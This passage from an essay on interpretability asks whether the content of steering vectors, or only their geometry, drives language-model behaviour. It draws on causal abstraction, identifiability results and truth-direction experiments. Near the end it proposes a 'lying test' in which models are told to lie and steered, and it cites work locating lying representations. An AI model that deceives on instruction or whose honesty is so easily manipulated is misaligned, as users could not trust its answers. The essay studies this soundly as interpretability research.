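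The problem is that the result depends on how we change the digit. Total cholesterol has the same problem. Raising a patient's total by 20 makes heart disease more likely if the added cholesterol is all low-density and less likely if it is all high-density. A better test of whether a property matters is whether it has the same effect however we bring it about.

One way to test whether content matters is to find different vectors with the same content. Suppose several vectors, placed at the same point in a model, all represent that it snowed. If content matters, they should all make the model expect a late train to about the same degree. A skeptic expects the effects to depend on the vectors' geometry. On this view, two vectors that differ in length, or in their angles to the weights that act on them, should have different effects unless the later layers happen to respond to something they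 share.

The test is circular if we decide which vectors have the same content by looking at how they affect the model's answers about trains. We need another basis, such as the inputs that normally produce them. One vector might come from a sentence in English, another from a sentence in French and a third from a table of weather readings. If all three have similar effects on the model's answers about trains, boots and canceled hikes, "represents that it snowed" is a good description of what they have in common. But if they also lie on the same side of a flat boundary in activation space, the skeptic can cite that shared property instead of the content.

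The opposite contrast keeps the vector and changes its content, but here the two sides' predictions are harder to separate. If researchers reverse the weights that read the vector, it may come to stand for the opposite, and the output will change. The defender will attribute this to the change in content, while the skeptic will point out that the weights are part of the geometry. If researchers instead change the rest of the prompt, later layers will combine the vector with different activations, and both sides again expect the output to change.

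The skeptic and the defender disagree only about content that depends partly on a model's history. Such content can change without affecting the output, as in the case Weslake discusses. The skeptic concludes that it has no causal role. A defender can answer that it explains something other than the next token, or that the part of content that matters here didn't change. The first contrast is therefore more useful for steering experiments.

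### A circuit inside a network

Causal abstraction makes the first contrast precise. It is a mapping under which interventions on a detailed system, such as a network, have the same effects as matching interventions on a simpler model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains it with a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects, such as a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and judges whether the relation within the first pair is the same as the relation within the second. The right answer is yes if the objects match within both pairs or within neither.

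A simple circuit can do the task. It has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are the same and 0 if they differ. B₂ compares A₃ and A₄ in the same way, and the output, C, compares B₁ and B₂.

A small network can do it too. It receives four numbers, x₁ to x₄, and its first hidden layer computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

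If we write d₁ for h₁ + h₂ and d₂ for h₃ + h₄, the remaining layers compute

y = max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

When y is 0 the network's answer is 1, and when y is positive its answer is 0.

Together, h₃ and h₄ play the role of B₂, though nothing in the network is labeled as a comparison. When x₃ and x₄ are the same, h₃ and h₄ are both 0, so we map (0, 0) to B₂ = 1. When x₃ and x₄ differ, either h₃ or h₄ is 1 and the other is 0, so we map (1, 0) and (0, 1) to B₂ = 0.

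Suppose the input is 1, 1, 0, 0. Both pairs match, so both comparisons are 1 and the circuit's output is 1. If we set B₂ to 0 without changing the inputs, the comparisons no longer agree, so the output becomes 0. To do the same in the network, we set (h₃, h₄) to (1, 0). Then d₁ is 0, d₂ is 1, and y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the network's answer also changes from 1 to 0. The table also includes an input whose first pair doesn't match.

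| Input | Edit | B₁, B₂ | Circuit's output | Network's y | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | none | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | B₂ set to 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | none | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | B₂ set to 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The general condition is

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the low-level system (the network), H is the high-level model (the circuit) and i is an intervention on L. The function τ translates states of the network into states of the circuit, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the circuit. The condition means that we get the same result whether we intervene on the network, run it and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention first and then run the circuit. It has to hold for every intervention that the mapping covers, including ones that set both comparisons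 at once.

The same edit to B₂ turns a 1 into a 0 for one input and a 0 into a 1 for the other. A vector that only made one answer more likely couldn't do this, so a similar experiment would settle whether Marks and Tegmark's direction only makes "TRUE" more likely.

It also includes the first contrast. Setting (h₃, h₄) to (0, 1) instead of (1, 0) has the same effect on the answer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses the term "fiber" for the set of low-level values that map to one high-level value. Here the fiber for "the second pair differs" contains two vectors. If two vectors in one fiber led to different answers, the condition would fail.

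### When adding a vector leaves the map

Steering adds to an activation instead of replacing it. Suppose we add (1, 0) to (h₃, h₄) to make this network treat the second pair as different. If the pair matches, the result is (1, 0), as intended. But if x₃ is 0 and x₄ is 1, the activation is already (0, 1), and adding the vector gives (1, 1). No input produces that state, and the mapping doesn't assign it a value.

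A large push causes a different problem. With (h₃, h₄) at (200, 0) and a first pair that differs, y is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, so the network's answer is 0, while the circuit's would be 1 because both pairs differ. The push was in the right direction but too big for the later layers to process as a comparison.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Causal Abstraction* that if swapping in activations from other inputs has the effects a high-level model predicts, we can control the network through that model's variables. But being able to control the network doesn't show that swaps would have those effects, because steering can push activations to values that no input produces. Steering can even work on a vector that is the same for every input and so carries no information about the input. Researchers can include steering edits in a causal abstraction, but unless they also include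 swaps, they may learn how to control a network without learning how it reasons.

### Is B₂ a content?

The inputs to the circuit could stand for anything. If A₃ and A₄ stand for the expressions on two faces, Geiger, Harding and Icard think that B₂ represents whether the expressions are the same, because it meets three criteria: it carries information about whether they match, the circuit uses that information to do the task, and B₂ can misrepresent. If both faces are smiling and we set B₂ to 0, B₂ is wrong, and the circuit may then give a wrong answer. They suggest that h₃ and h₄ have the same content because they play the same role in the network.

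The task here gives us a reason to call an activation correct or incorrect, which the threshold in the last section did not. But we stipulate what the inputs and output mean. If we attach the same circuit to pictures of arrows, B₂ represents whether two arrows point the same way, although every step of the computation is the same. Geiger, Harding and Icard allow that causal abstraction may capture only the "syntactic" side of implementing a computation. So causal abstraction can show that a network has a state with the causal role a content would need, but a skeptic can still ask what the content adds to that role.

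### Can any network implement any algorithm?

In a trained network, a comparison rarely has its own units. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues report that one cannot tell from the weights of a network trained on the matching task whether it uses the two comparisons, but that rotating the hidden layer's activations shows that it does. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, and some of the new coordinates behave like B₁ and B₂. Projecting activations onto a truth direction is a simple redescription of this kind, with one coordinate of interest.

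Stranger redescriptions are possible. Suppose one unit in a circuit compares the first pair of inputs and another computes the final answer directly from all four. No unit compares the second pair, but we can recover that comparison by comparing the first unit with the answer. Under this redescription, the circuit implements the algorithm with two comparisons. "Setting B₁ to 0" then means fixing the first unit at 0 and also rewiring the second, so that its output is 1 only if A₃ and A₄ differ. Many people will feel that this circuit doesn't really work by making two comparisons.

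Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on redescription the problem is general. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
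- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network, as long as the interventions use only values that some input can produce. The theorem implies that a network trained to compare shapes implements every suitable algorithm for comparing shapes, though not that it also plays chess. Saying that the network implements a particular shape-comparison algorithm is therefore uninformative.

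Roughly, this is possible because the mapping can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Each layer keeps all the information about the input, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input from the activations, calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs and give it its own coordinate. After someone changes that coordinate, the reverse mapping can produce an activation that leads to the required output.

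Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice. They measured how often a network's output after a swap agreed with the algorithm's. On the matching task, a complicated mapping produced agreement over 80 percent of the time in a small, untrained network with random weights. They then tested the Pythia language models on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, for the order in which the names appeared. Complicated mappings produced perfect agreement with this algorithm in models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm with trained models that were too small to have learned the task.

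This problem is less serious for truth directions computed as a difference of means. Researchers don't tune these directions to produce the right output, so the directions are likely to supply little of the computation credited to the model. The risk is greater when researchers optimize a direction or a mapping for its effects, and it grows with the mapping's complexity.

### Limits on the mapping

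One reply to the theorem is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. The proof doesn't cover these, and in the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear mappings became more successful during training as the model's own performance improved. A complicated mapping worked almost perfectly throughout, even before training started. Linear mappings therefore seem to better reflect what the model has learned, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn this intuition into an argument. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may compute part of the answer themselves. A rule against nonlinear mappings would also be a mistake if models store some information nonlinearly, as a few small networks appear to do.

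A better reason to prefer some mappings is that they generalize. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complicated mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it failed. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that what they learned would apply to new ones.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some mapping satisfies the condition, since any such mapping tells us how to control the network, at least in principle. But we usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in new cases. For example, if a child compares shapes and faces by making two general comparisons, she should also be able to handle a task with shapes and arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. A mapping onto states that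 the system itself uses to handle new inputs gives us reason to expect this, while a contrived mapping does not. They cite work in which linear mappings helped to predict how language models would do on unfamiliar versions of a task.

This reply especially suits a defender of content, because the claim that a state represents that two things are the same has implications for untested cases. If a vector has the predicted effects for faces but not for arrows, it represented at most sameness of expression, not sameness in general.

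### What a steering result licenses

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies similar standards to research on language models. It uses Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question. Observations can show that a vector is correlated with a behavior. Interventions can show that changing the vector changes the behavior, on average, for the prompts tested. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different. Evidence for an answer on one rung doesn't by itself support an answer on the next.

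Steering belongs on the middle rung. If the probabilities of a model's outputs change with the strength α, researchers have found what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle. This doesn't yet show that the model represents honesty, for example, or that it has an internal variable for truth. The vector may combine several concepts, other vectors may have the same effect, and the edit may work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on how models work internally and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the methods supported.

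Counterfactual questions about steering are unusually easy in one respect. Nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it on the same occasion, but researchers can run a model on the same prompt with and without the edit and compare the probabilities. They can therefore learn what the model would have done with that prompt if they had added v. To learn what it would have done if it had taken the statement to be true, they also need to know that adding v makes the model take the statement to be true and changes nothing else that matters.

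Joshi and colleagues list evidence that would help. The vector should have the same effect on new kinds of prompt, it should leave unrelated behavior alone, and ideally it should fit into a causal abstraction in which interventions on it combine properly with interventions on other variables. In the matching network, setting either comparison to 0 when both pairs match gives the answer 0, but setting both to 0 gives 1. Someone who tested the two edits only separately, and only on matching pairs, might conclude that each simply pushes the network toward 0.

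## Would a vector without the right content do the same?

Suppose that adding a truth direction makes a model call a false statement "TRUE". Researchers may conclude that the direction had this effect because it represents truth. That conclusion would be doubtful if a vector unrelated to truth worked just as well. To find out, researchers steer with other vectors and compare the results. How well this comparison tests the conclusion depends heavily on which vectors they choose.

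### Vectors with the same effect

*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that researchers can't determine a unique steering vector from a model's outputs. The paper calls a vector identifiable if no other vector, except a rescaled copy, gives the same outputs for every prompt and steering strength. Its main proposition, which assumes that researchers can read and edit the activations at one layer, is that for any steering vector, infinitely many vectors pointing in other directions have the same effects.

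The argument starts from an approximation for small edits:

change in output ≈ αJv

The output here is the list of logits, the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. The Jacobian J is a matrix of the rates at which each logit changes with each number in the activation. The null space of J is the set of vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Adding one of these to the steering vector v makes no difference, because J(v + v₀) = Jv.

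For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, and the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE" rises one-for-one with their sum. Then adding v = (2, 0) raises the preference by 2. The vector (−2, 2) leaves the sum unchanged, so it is in the null space. Adding it to v gives (0, 2), which is at right angles to v but also raises the preference by 2.

The proposition assumes that the network's functions are differentiable almost everywhere, that prompts vary enough for different traits to produce different activations, and that steering can affect the output at all. The proof also needs J to have a null space, which these assumptions don't guarantee. To support this further requirement, Venkatesh and Kurapath report a measured effective rank of 57 in Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, meaning that J responds appreciably to only 57 independent directions. But the proposition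 is about all prompts, and J changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that makes no difference for one prompt may make a large difference for another.

They also tested vectors for formality, politeness and humor on two models. For each trait, they computed a difference of means, v, from 50 pairs of prompts. They then drew a random vector, removed its component along v to get an orthogonal vector v⊥, and steered the model with v and with v + v⊥ on 100 new prompts. They scored the results with simple word-based rules. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference between the two sets of scores was a negligible 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.10 in Llama-3.1-8B. They also report that orthogonal vectors kept about 95 to 100 percent of the original steering effect.

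v + v⊥ still contains all of v, so comparing it with v can't show that v was unnecessary. The paper describes the 95 to 100 percent as the effect of v⊥ alone. If that is right, the null space can't explain it, because a vector in the null space has no effect when added by itself. The scoring may explain it instead. The formality scores for the two kinds of steering differed by less than 0.022, which the paper equates to less than 2.5 percent, so the scores must have been around 0.9 out of 1. If the model's text was already that formal without steering, a vector that did nothing would have scored about as well as v. In Qwen, adding v⊥ to v also changed the logits about as much as v itself had, so v and v + v⊥ were equivalent only by the word-based scores, not in their effects on the output.

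Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they tested only the middle layers of two models, used word-based scores instead of human judgments, and relied on a linear approximation in their proof. They also describe conditions that could single out one vector, such as having stable effects across many kinds of prompt, but leave testing these to future work.

Even if the proposition is correct, it doesn't make content causally irrelevant. The vectors v and v + v₀ differ only in a way that doesn't affect the later layers, much as the shade of red doesn't affect whether Yablo's pigeon pecks. The proposition does mean that a steering result doesn't justify calling any one vector *the* vector for truth.

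### Beating a random vector

In most experiments, random vectors do much worse than the chosen one. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The researchers took each model's activations from just before the reasoning began and computed the difference between the mean for questions it went on to answer "yes" and the mean for those it went on to answer "no". They then added either this vector or a random vector of the same length, at right angles to it, at every later token.

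The chosen vector changed more answers than the random vectors did for every model and task. But the random vectors also changed many, and with stronger steering the proportion tended to level off near 50 percent, as we would expect if the model had started guessing. The gap was widest in the two largest models, with 7 and 9 billion weights, because the random vectors disturbed them less, not because the chosen vector worked unusually well. Cox and colleagues concede that they also steered the tokens where the model states its answer, so part of the effect may be a direct push toward "yes" or "no".

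Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, puts a number on the gap. Raj steered four models toward and away from seven behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal, and measured the probability of the intended answer on new multiple-choice questions. Averaged over 109 combinations of model, behavior and strength, the chosen vectors raised this probability by 12.4 percentage points. Three kinds of control had average effects near zero:

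- random vectors of the same length
- vectors computed from the same examples with the labels shuffled
- random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the chosen vector did

The last control matters because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. However, the advantage didn't always appear when the models answered in their own words. Both adding and subtracting the hallucination vector made the models hallucinate slightly more. Raj also notes that a direction can outperform the controls without being the only one that represents the behavior.

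A random vector isn't necessarily neutral either. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the share of outputs in a category called "social" by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. When the chosen direction was used to push toward the category, the share was about 24 and 34 points higher than with the random direction. Without the random control, readers could have mistaken part of the disturbance that any vector causes for an effect of the chosen one.

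Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) set a higher standard in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*. A vector for Paris has to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, a vector for Tokyo has to do the reverse, and random vectors have to do neither. In five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, between 71 and 100 percent of the concepts passed. The Tokyo vector is an important control because, unlike a random vector, it has content of its own.

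### Controls that are harder to beat

Random vectors are a weak control because they rarely point in a direction similar to that of the vector being tested. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between random vectors is typically about 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. So a vector that outperforms a thousand random vectors has been shown to outperform only vectors that are almost at right angles to it.

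*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with 960 alternatives of three kinds. Some were random vectors, and others were random combinations of the eight directions along which the activations varied most. The rest were made from the same 128 pairs of examples as the original vector, but with the sign of each pair's difference chosen at random before averaging. Luo and colleagues scaled all of the vectors to disturb unrelated predictions equally. The original vector shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 logits.

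| Alternative vectors | 95 percent had an effect below | Number that beat the original | Typical size of cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.01 |
| Main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 |
| Pairs reversed at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 |

The original vector failed the preset test against the vectors with reversed pairs. Many of these shuffled vectors still pointed in much the same direction as the original, so the failure doesn't show that shuffling the labels removed the content and left the effect in place. If every pair's difference lies roughly along one line, reversing some of them and averaging gives another vector along that line, and rescaling restores its length. All four vectors that beat the original had cosines with it above 0.8. Among the shuffled vectors, the rank correlation between the effect and the cosine with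 the original was 0.94.

A skeptic could cite this correlation as evidence that the effect depends on angles. A defender could answer that vectors close to the original represent nearly the same thing and so should have nearly the same effect. Vectors that differ only in their angle to the original can't settle this, so we need one whose content differs in a way we can specify independently.

Xu and Sun (2026) used such vectors in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They built one from instructions to apply Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another from instructions to apply utilitarianism, which judges an act by the welfare it produces. They subtracted the activations for a neutral instruction from those for each framework's instructions. A separate model then scored from 0 to 1 how far each answer to a moral dilemma applied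 each framework.

Asking for a framework in words separated the two scores by 0.75 to 1 point. With the vectors, they differed by at most a few hundredths of a point, and some pairs of answers were identical word for word. A researcher who had tested the Kantian vector only against random vectors might have concluded that it worked because of its Kantian content.

Xu and Sun explain the result by splitting the vectors into a shared part s and a specific part d:

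v(Kant) = s + d

v(utilitarian) = s − d

The specific part made up only 5 to 8 percent of each vector's squared length, so the cosine between the two vectors was between about 0.84 and 0.90. The shared part closely resembled the effect of asking the model to apply an ethical framework without naming one. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had much less in common, and each moved the answers toward its own tone. So content may well have mattered in both cases, but the content of the ethical vectors was more general than their names.

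Properties other than truth could explain a truth direction's effects too, such as what is probable, what people commonly believe or what the model is about to say. For example, Marks and Tegmark's direction from likely and unlikely text steered surprisingly well. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes a more worrying case. In three models, it identified an "arithmetic truth" subspace, a small set of directions that could be edited to correct the model's wrong verdicts on sums. On new sums, a probe on this subspace detected the model's own verdict perfectly but did no better than chance at detecting whether the sum was correct. The subspace therefore contained the model's verdict rather than the truth, and editing it could correct a mistake simply by reversing that verdict.

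### Looking for the concept inside the vector

Instead of comparing effects, researchers can try to find out what a steering vector is made of. For this they use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of directions, called features, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed vector, each d is the direction of a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. For any text, most of the strengths are zero and none is negative. People or other models label the features, usually based on the texts that activate them, so one feature might be labeled "snow".

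Shukla reasoned in *Behavior Is Not Representation* that if a steering vector encodes a concept, an autoencoder should find that concept's feature in it. Shukla tested vectors for 950 concepts, built by four methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B. For every method and layer, the matching feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4 percent of the concepts (about 4 of the 950), which wasn't significantly better than chance. Some vectors resembled autoencoder features, but mostly those for formatting and syntax. The vectors with the largest effects on behavior, which Shukla had optimized by gradient descent, were nearly at right angles to the features for their concepts.

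If the features are the model's concepts, these vectors work without containing the concepts they are named after, though the autoencoder may have failed to detect those concepts. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that steering vectors differ from the activations autoencoders learn to reconstruct and contain negative amounts of some features. Suppose that true statements activate feature A with strength 3 and false statements activate feature B with strength 3. The difference of means is then 3d(A) − 3d(B), where d(A) and d(B) are the features' directions. The autoencoder can't represent the second term because its feature strengths can't be negative.

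Shukla may also have looked for the wrong feature. A feature that responds to a concept in the input doesn't always make the model write about that concept. According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled steering scores compared with an earlier evaluation. A good steering vector might therefore match a feature whose input-based label doesn't mention the concept.

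Researchers could check the autoencoder by giving it the difference between activations for texts that are plainly about snow and texts that are not. If it missed the snow feature there too, we would learn little from its failure to find the feature in a steering vector. Until someone does this, Shukla's result is mainly evidence against the view that each successful steering vector is a copy of one labeled feature.

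### A readable variable that may do nothing

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, report the opposite combination, information they could read from the activations but couldn't use to change behavior. People tend to take more risks after a loss on paper than after a settled one. Walsh and Barkett gave Google's Gemma 3 4B stories about settled and unsettled outcomes and computed a direction at layer 18 as the difference of means across 756 matched pairs. The direction also distinguished the two kinds of outcome in new stories.

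They then added the direction while the model chose a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The median change was zero for both choices at every strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they steered toward "settled" and by 12 francs when they steered toward "unsettled", so reversing the vector didn't reverse its effect.

This result is hard to interpret, although it seems to show a state that is epiphenomenal in the strong sense, where the vehicle itself does nothing. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model to classify the outcomes, steering toward "settled" raised the share it called settled only from 14 to about 20 percent. If the edit barely changed the model's own classification, it may not have changed what the model took the story to be about, and we would then have no reason to expect a different wager. The classification test also had problems,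 including instructions that appeared twice in some prompts, and in the main experiment steering often spoiled the format of the answers. Even without steering, the model's choices didn't follow the human pattern, so treating an outcome as settled may never have affected how much risk it took.

Failure to decode information from a vector is also poor evidence that the information is missing. Function vectors make a model perform a task it wasn't told to do, such as giving the opposite of a word. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports that some of them steer models with over 90 percent accuracy even though converting them into words gives incoherent lists. In five cases, none of the decoders tested could find the relevant information. The paper suggests that these vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than answers. If so, their contents are more like a command, which can be carried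 out but can't be true or false, than like the belief that it snowed.

### Moving a state from one model to another

If content matters, a state moved to another model should keep its effects only if it keeps its content. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) trained small networks to convert one model's activations for a question into another model's activations for that question. For three pairs of models, 45 to 50 percent of the converted activations were closest to the correct one out of 20 candidates, compared with 5 percent expected by chance.

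Cárdenas Piepereit then put the converted activation into the second model at the end of the prompt "Answer:", had the model generate text, and checked whether its representation of that text was closest to its representation of the original question. For transfers from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, it was in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the activation came from a different question. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and there was no effect for the other two pairs of models.

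The successful trials rarely produced the right answer. After a transfer of "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3-mini wrote about the area of a triangle. After a transfer of a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle, it wrote about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the experiment transferred a vehicle but not its content.

That description seems partly backward. The two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, so the conversion couldn't move the original vector and had to replace it with a new one. A rough resemblance in subject matter remained, such as a question about counting the parts of something, so a small part of the content survived a complete change of vehicle. Researchers could check whether the conversion removed the reference to the bicycle by inserting Phi-3-mini's own activation for the bicycle question in the same place. If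 the model still writes about animals' legs, the conversion didn't cause the loss.

### Idle content, many vehicles or another route

A skeptic could argue that content plays no causal role if several very different vectors all made a model call false translations "TRUE", but those vectors would have to differ in content by some standard other than their effects. Random vectors are the obvious candidates for having no relevant content, and so far they usually do much worse than the chosen vector. The ethical vectors had almost the same effects, but they also shared most of their content.

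Alternatively, the different vectors may carry the same content. *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports that function vectors for the same concept are nearly at right angles when one comes from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice ones. If both vectors have the same effects on new kinds of question, those effects are easier to predict from the concept than from the vectors' directions. If each works well only in the format it came from, their contents are probably narrower, such as "give the opposite, as a multiple-choice answer". The paper also identifies other vectors, built from different components of the network, that represent a concept more consistently across formats. These would be better candidates for carrying the concept itself.

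The vectors might also have changed the output without acting on the states that normally represent whether a statement is true. A vector that makes the token "TRUE" more likely after any text would do this, and very large edits make such side effects more likely. In some versions of Jayabahu's game with a secret bit, pushing along the direction for the bit made the model more honest when the bit was 1 and less honest when it was 0. The same thing would happen if the push simply made the answer "1" more likely.

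Differences in how strongly vectors steer are poor evidence for any of these explanations. Yu and colleagues found that vectors from examples with a wide gap between correct and wrong answers steered more strongly, but much of this advantage disappeared when they made the vectors equally long. The tests in the table would be more useful.

| Test | If content is idle | If one content has many vehicles | If the push takes another route |
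|---|---|---|---|
| Use equally long vectors with unrelated contents | Some work just as well | They work much less well | Some work as well, if they favor the same answer |
| Use vectors for the same content from different sources, on new tasks | Effects differ with the vectors' geometry | Effects are similar | Effects are similar only where the same words count as the answer |
| Restore the model's usual truth-related state after steering | The answer changes back | The answer changes back | The answer stays changed |

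The last test requires researchers to know where the unsteered model registers its verdict. Suppose it does so at layer 20, and they steer at layer 15. Steering raises the probability of "TRUE" for a false statement from 0.2 to 0.8. They then run the steered model again, but reset the verdict state at layer 20 to its value in the unsteered run. If the probability falls to 0.25, nearly all of the effect passed through that state. If it falls only to 0.75, the vector changed the answer mostly by another route, and what the verdict state represents can't explain the change. This test can't separate idle content from content with many vehicles, because a skeptic also expects the model's usual vehicle to matter. To separate them, researchers need the comparison with unrelated contents, and they should include close competitors such as "probable" and "widely believed", since those are the most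 likely to be mistaken for truth.

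## Does a steered state have the further effects its content predicts?

Suppose researchers steer a model to answer that a bridge is closed. If the steered state has the content that the bridge is closed, this answer should be only one of its effects. The model should also route drivers around the bridge when they ask for directions. Its answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of Peru is, should stay the same. If it is then given a report that the bridge has reopened, it should change its answer. And if someone has told it to lie, it should answer that the bridge is open.

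Many vectors could make the word "closed" more likely, but far fewer could produce this whole pattern. A single edit should produce it if, as Fodor requires, the causal relations among states match the logical and evidential relations among their contents.

### What a belief has to do

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for a belief-like state, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy means that the state is mostly right about things we would expect the model to know, and uniformity means that researchers can read it the same way across topics. Probes can test both, while coherence and use matter more for steering.

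If a model has coherent beliefs and strongly believes that Paris is in France, it also strongly disbelieves that Paris is not in France. It treats "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same way as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Steering how the model treats one statement should therefore change how it treats that statement's negation and paraphrases. But coherence alone can't identify belief, because other properties of sentences have much the same logical structure. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples include being both true and easy to verify.

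A model uses a state if it relies on it as it would on a belief when working out what to write. In an imagined test, a model advises someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it has used the edited state to choose its advice. This would be better evidence of use than a change from "TRUE" to "FALSE" in the model's output after the umbrella sentence.

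*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying the representation of a belief the model had not selected moved its final decision in the intended direction significantly more often than chance. The intervention could change the answer even when the experimenters held fixed the text the model had already written. This is evidence that the model used the belief in making its decision, provided that they amplified the belief itself and not a leaning toward the decision.

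Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, takes a further standard from the philosopher Martin Davies. Davies requires a common cause, meaning a single internal factor behind all the outputs that depend on the same fact. A network would not meet this standard if it had memorized separate responses to "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". Researchers can distinguish the two cases by intervening on the network. Changing a common cause should change every answer about the tower's location, whereas changing one memorized response affects only that response.

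Budding's main evidence comes from Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The edited model also changed its answers to paraphrased questions and described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. But edits don't always spread this far. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cohen and colleagues (2024) in which an edit to one fact did not carry over to other facts that depend on it.

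A common cause may have no content. Budding follows Davies in requiring only that the inputs and outputs have meanings, and leaves open whether the factor between them has one. A skeptic can therefore accept that a single factor causes all the answers about the Eiffel Tower but deny that this factor is about the Eiffel Tower.

Researchers also have to check, with a wide range of questions, that unrelated answers stay the same. A vector that made a model call everything closed would also change the directions it gives drivers. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026), which steered a model's answers about what characters in stories believe, used 225 prompts on facts, arithmetic, language and code for this check.

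To test how the steering changed the answer, the same experimenters left the steering in place but reset the signals that certain attention heads use to look up locations in the story. This reversed the change in the answer significantly more than matched controls did. At least part of the effect therefore passed through the mechanism that the model normally uses to find the answer.

### The lying test

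Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would help a model whether its goal is to tell the truth or to deceive, but that its behavior would be very different in the two cases. This suggests a test in which researchers steer a model toward "the bridge is closed", tell it to lie, and ask about the bridge. If the model now believes the bridge is closed, it should say "open", but if the vector only makes the word "closed" more likely, it should say "closed".

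That answer isn't enough by itself, because a vector that made the model honest despite its instructions would also produce "open" if the model had taken the bridge to be open all along. So researchers should also steer the model when it is instructed to be honest, and include a second bridge that it already takes to be closed.

| What the edit does | Open bridge, told to be honest | Open bridge, told to lie | Closed bridge, told to be honest | Closed bridge, told to lie |
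|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "open" | "closed" | "closed" | "open" |
| Makes the model take the bridge to be closed | "closed" | "open" | "closed" | "open" |
| Favors the word "closed" | "closed" | "closed" | "closed" | "closed" |
| Makes the model honest | "open" | "open" | "closed" | "closed" |
| Reverses the model's intention | "closed" | "open" | "open" | "closed" |

These possibilities are plausible. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) describes a representation that flipped when a model was told to lie, and suggests it could be a "truth" bit, an "intent" bit or something related to the answer tokens.

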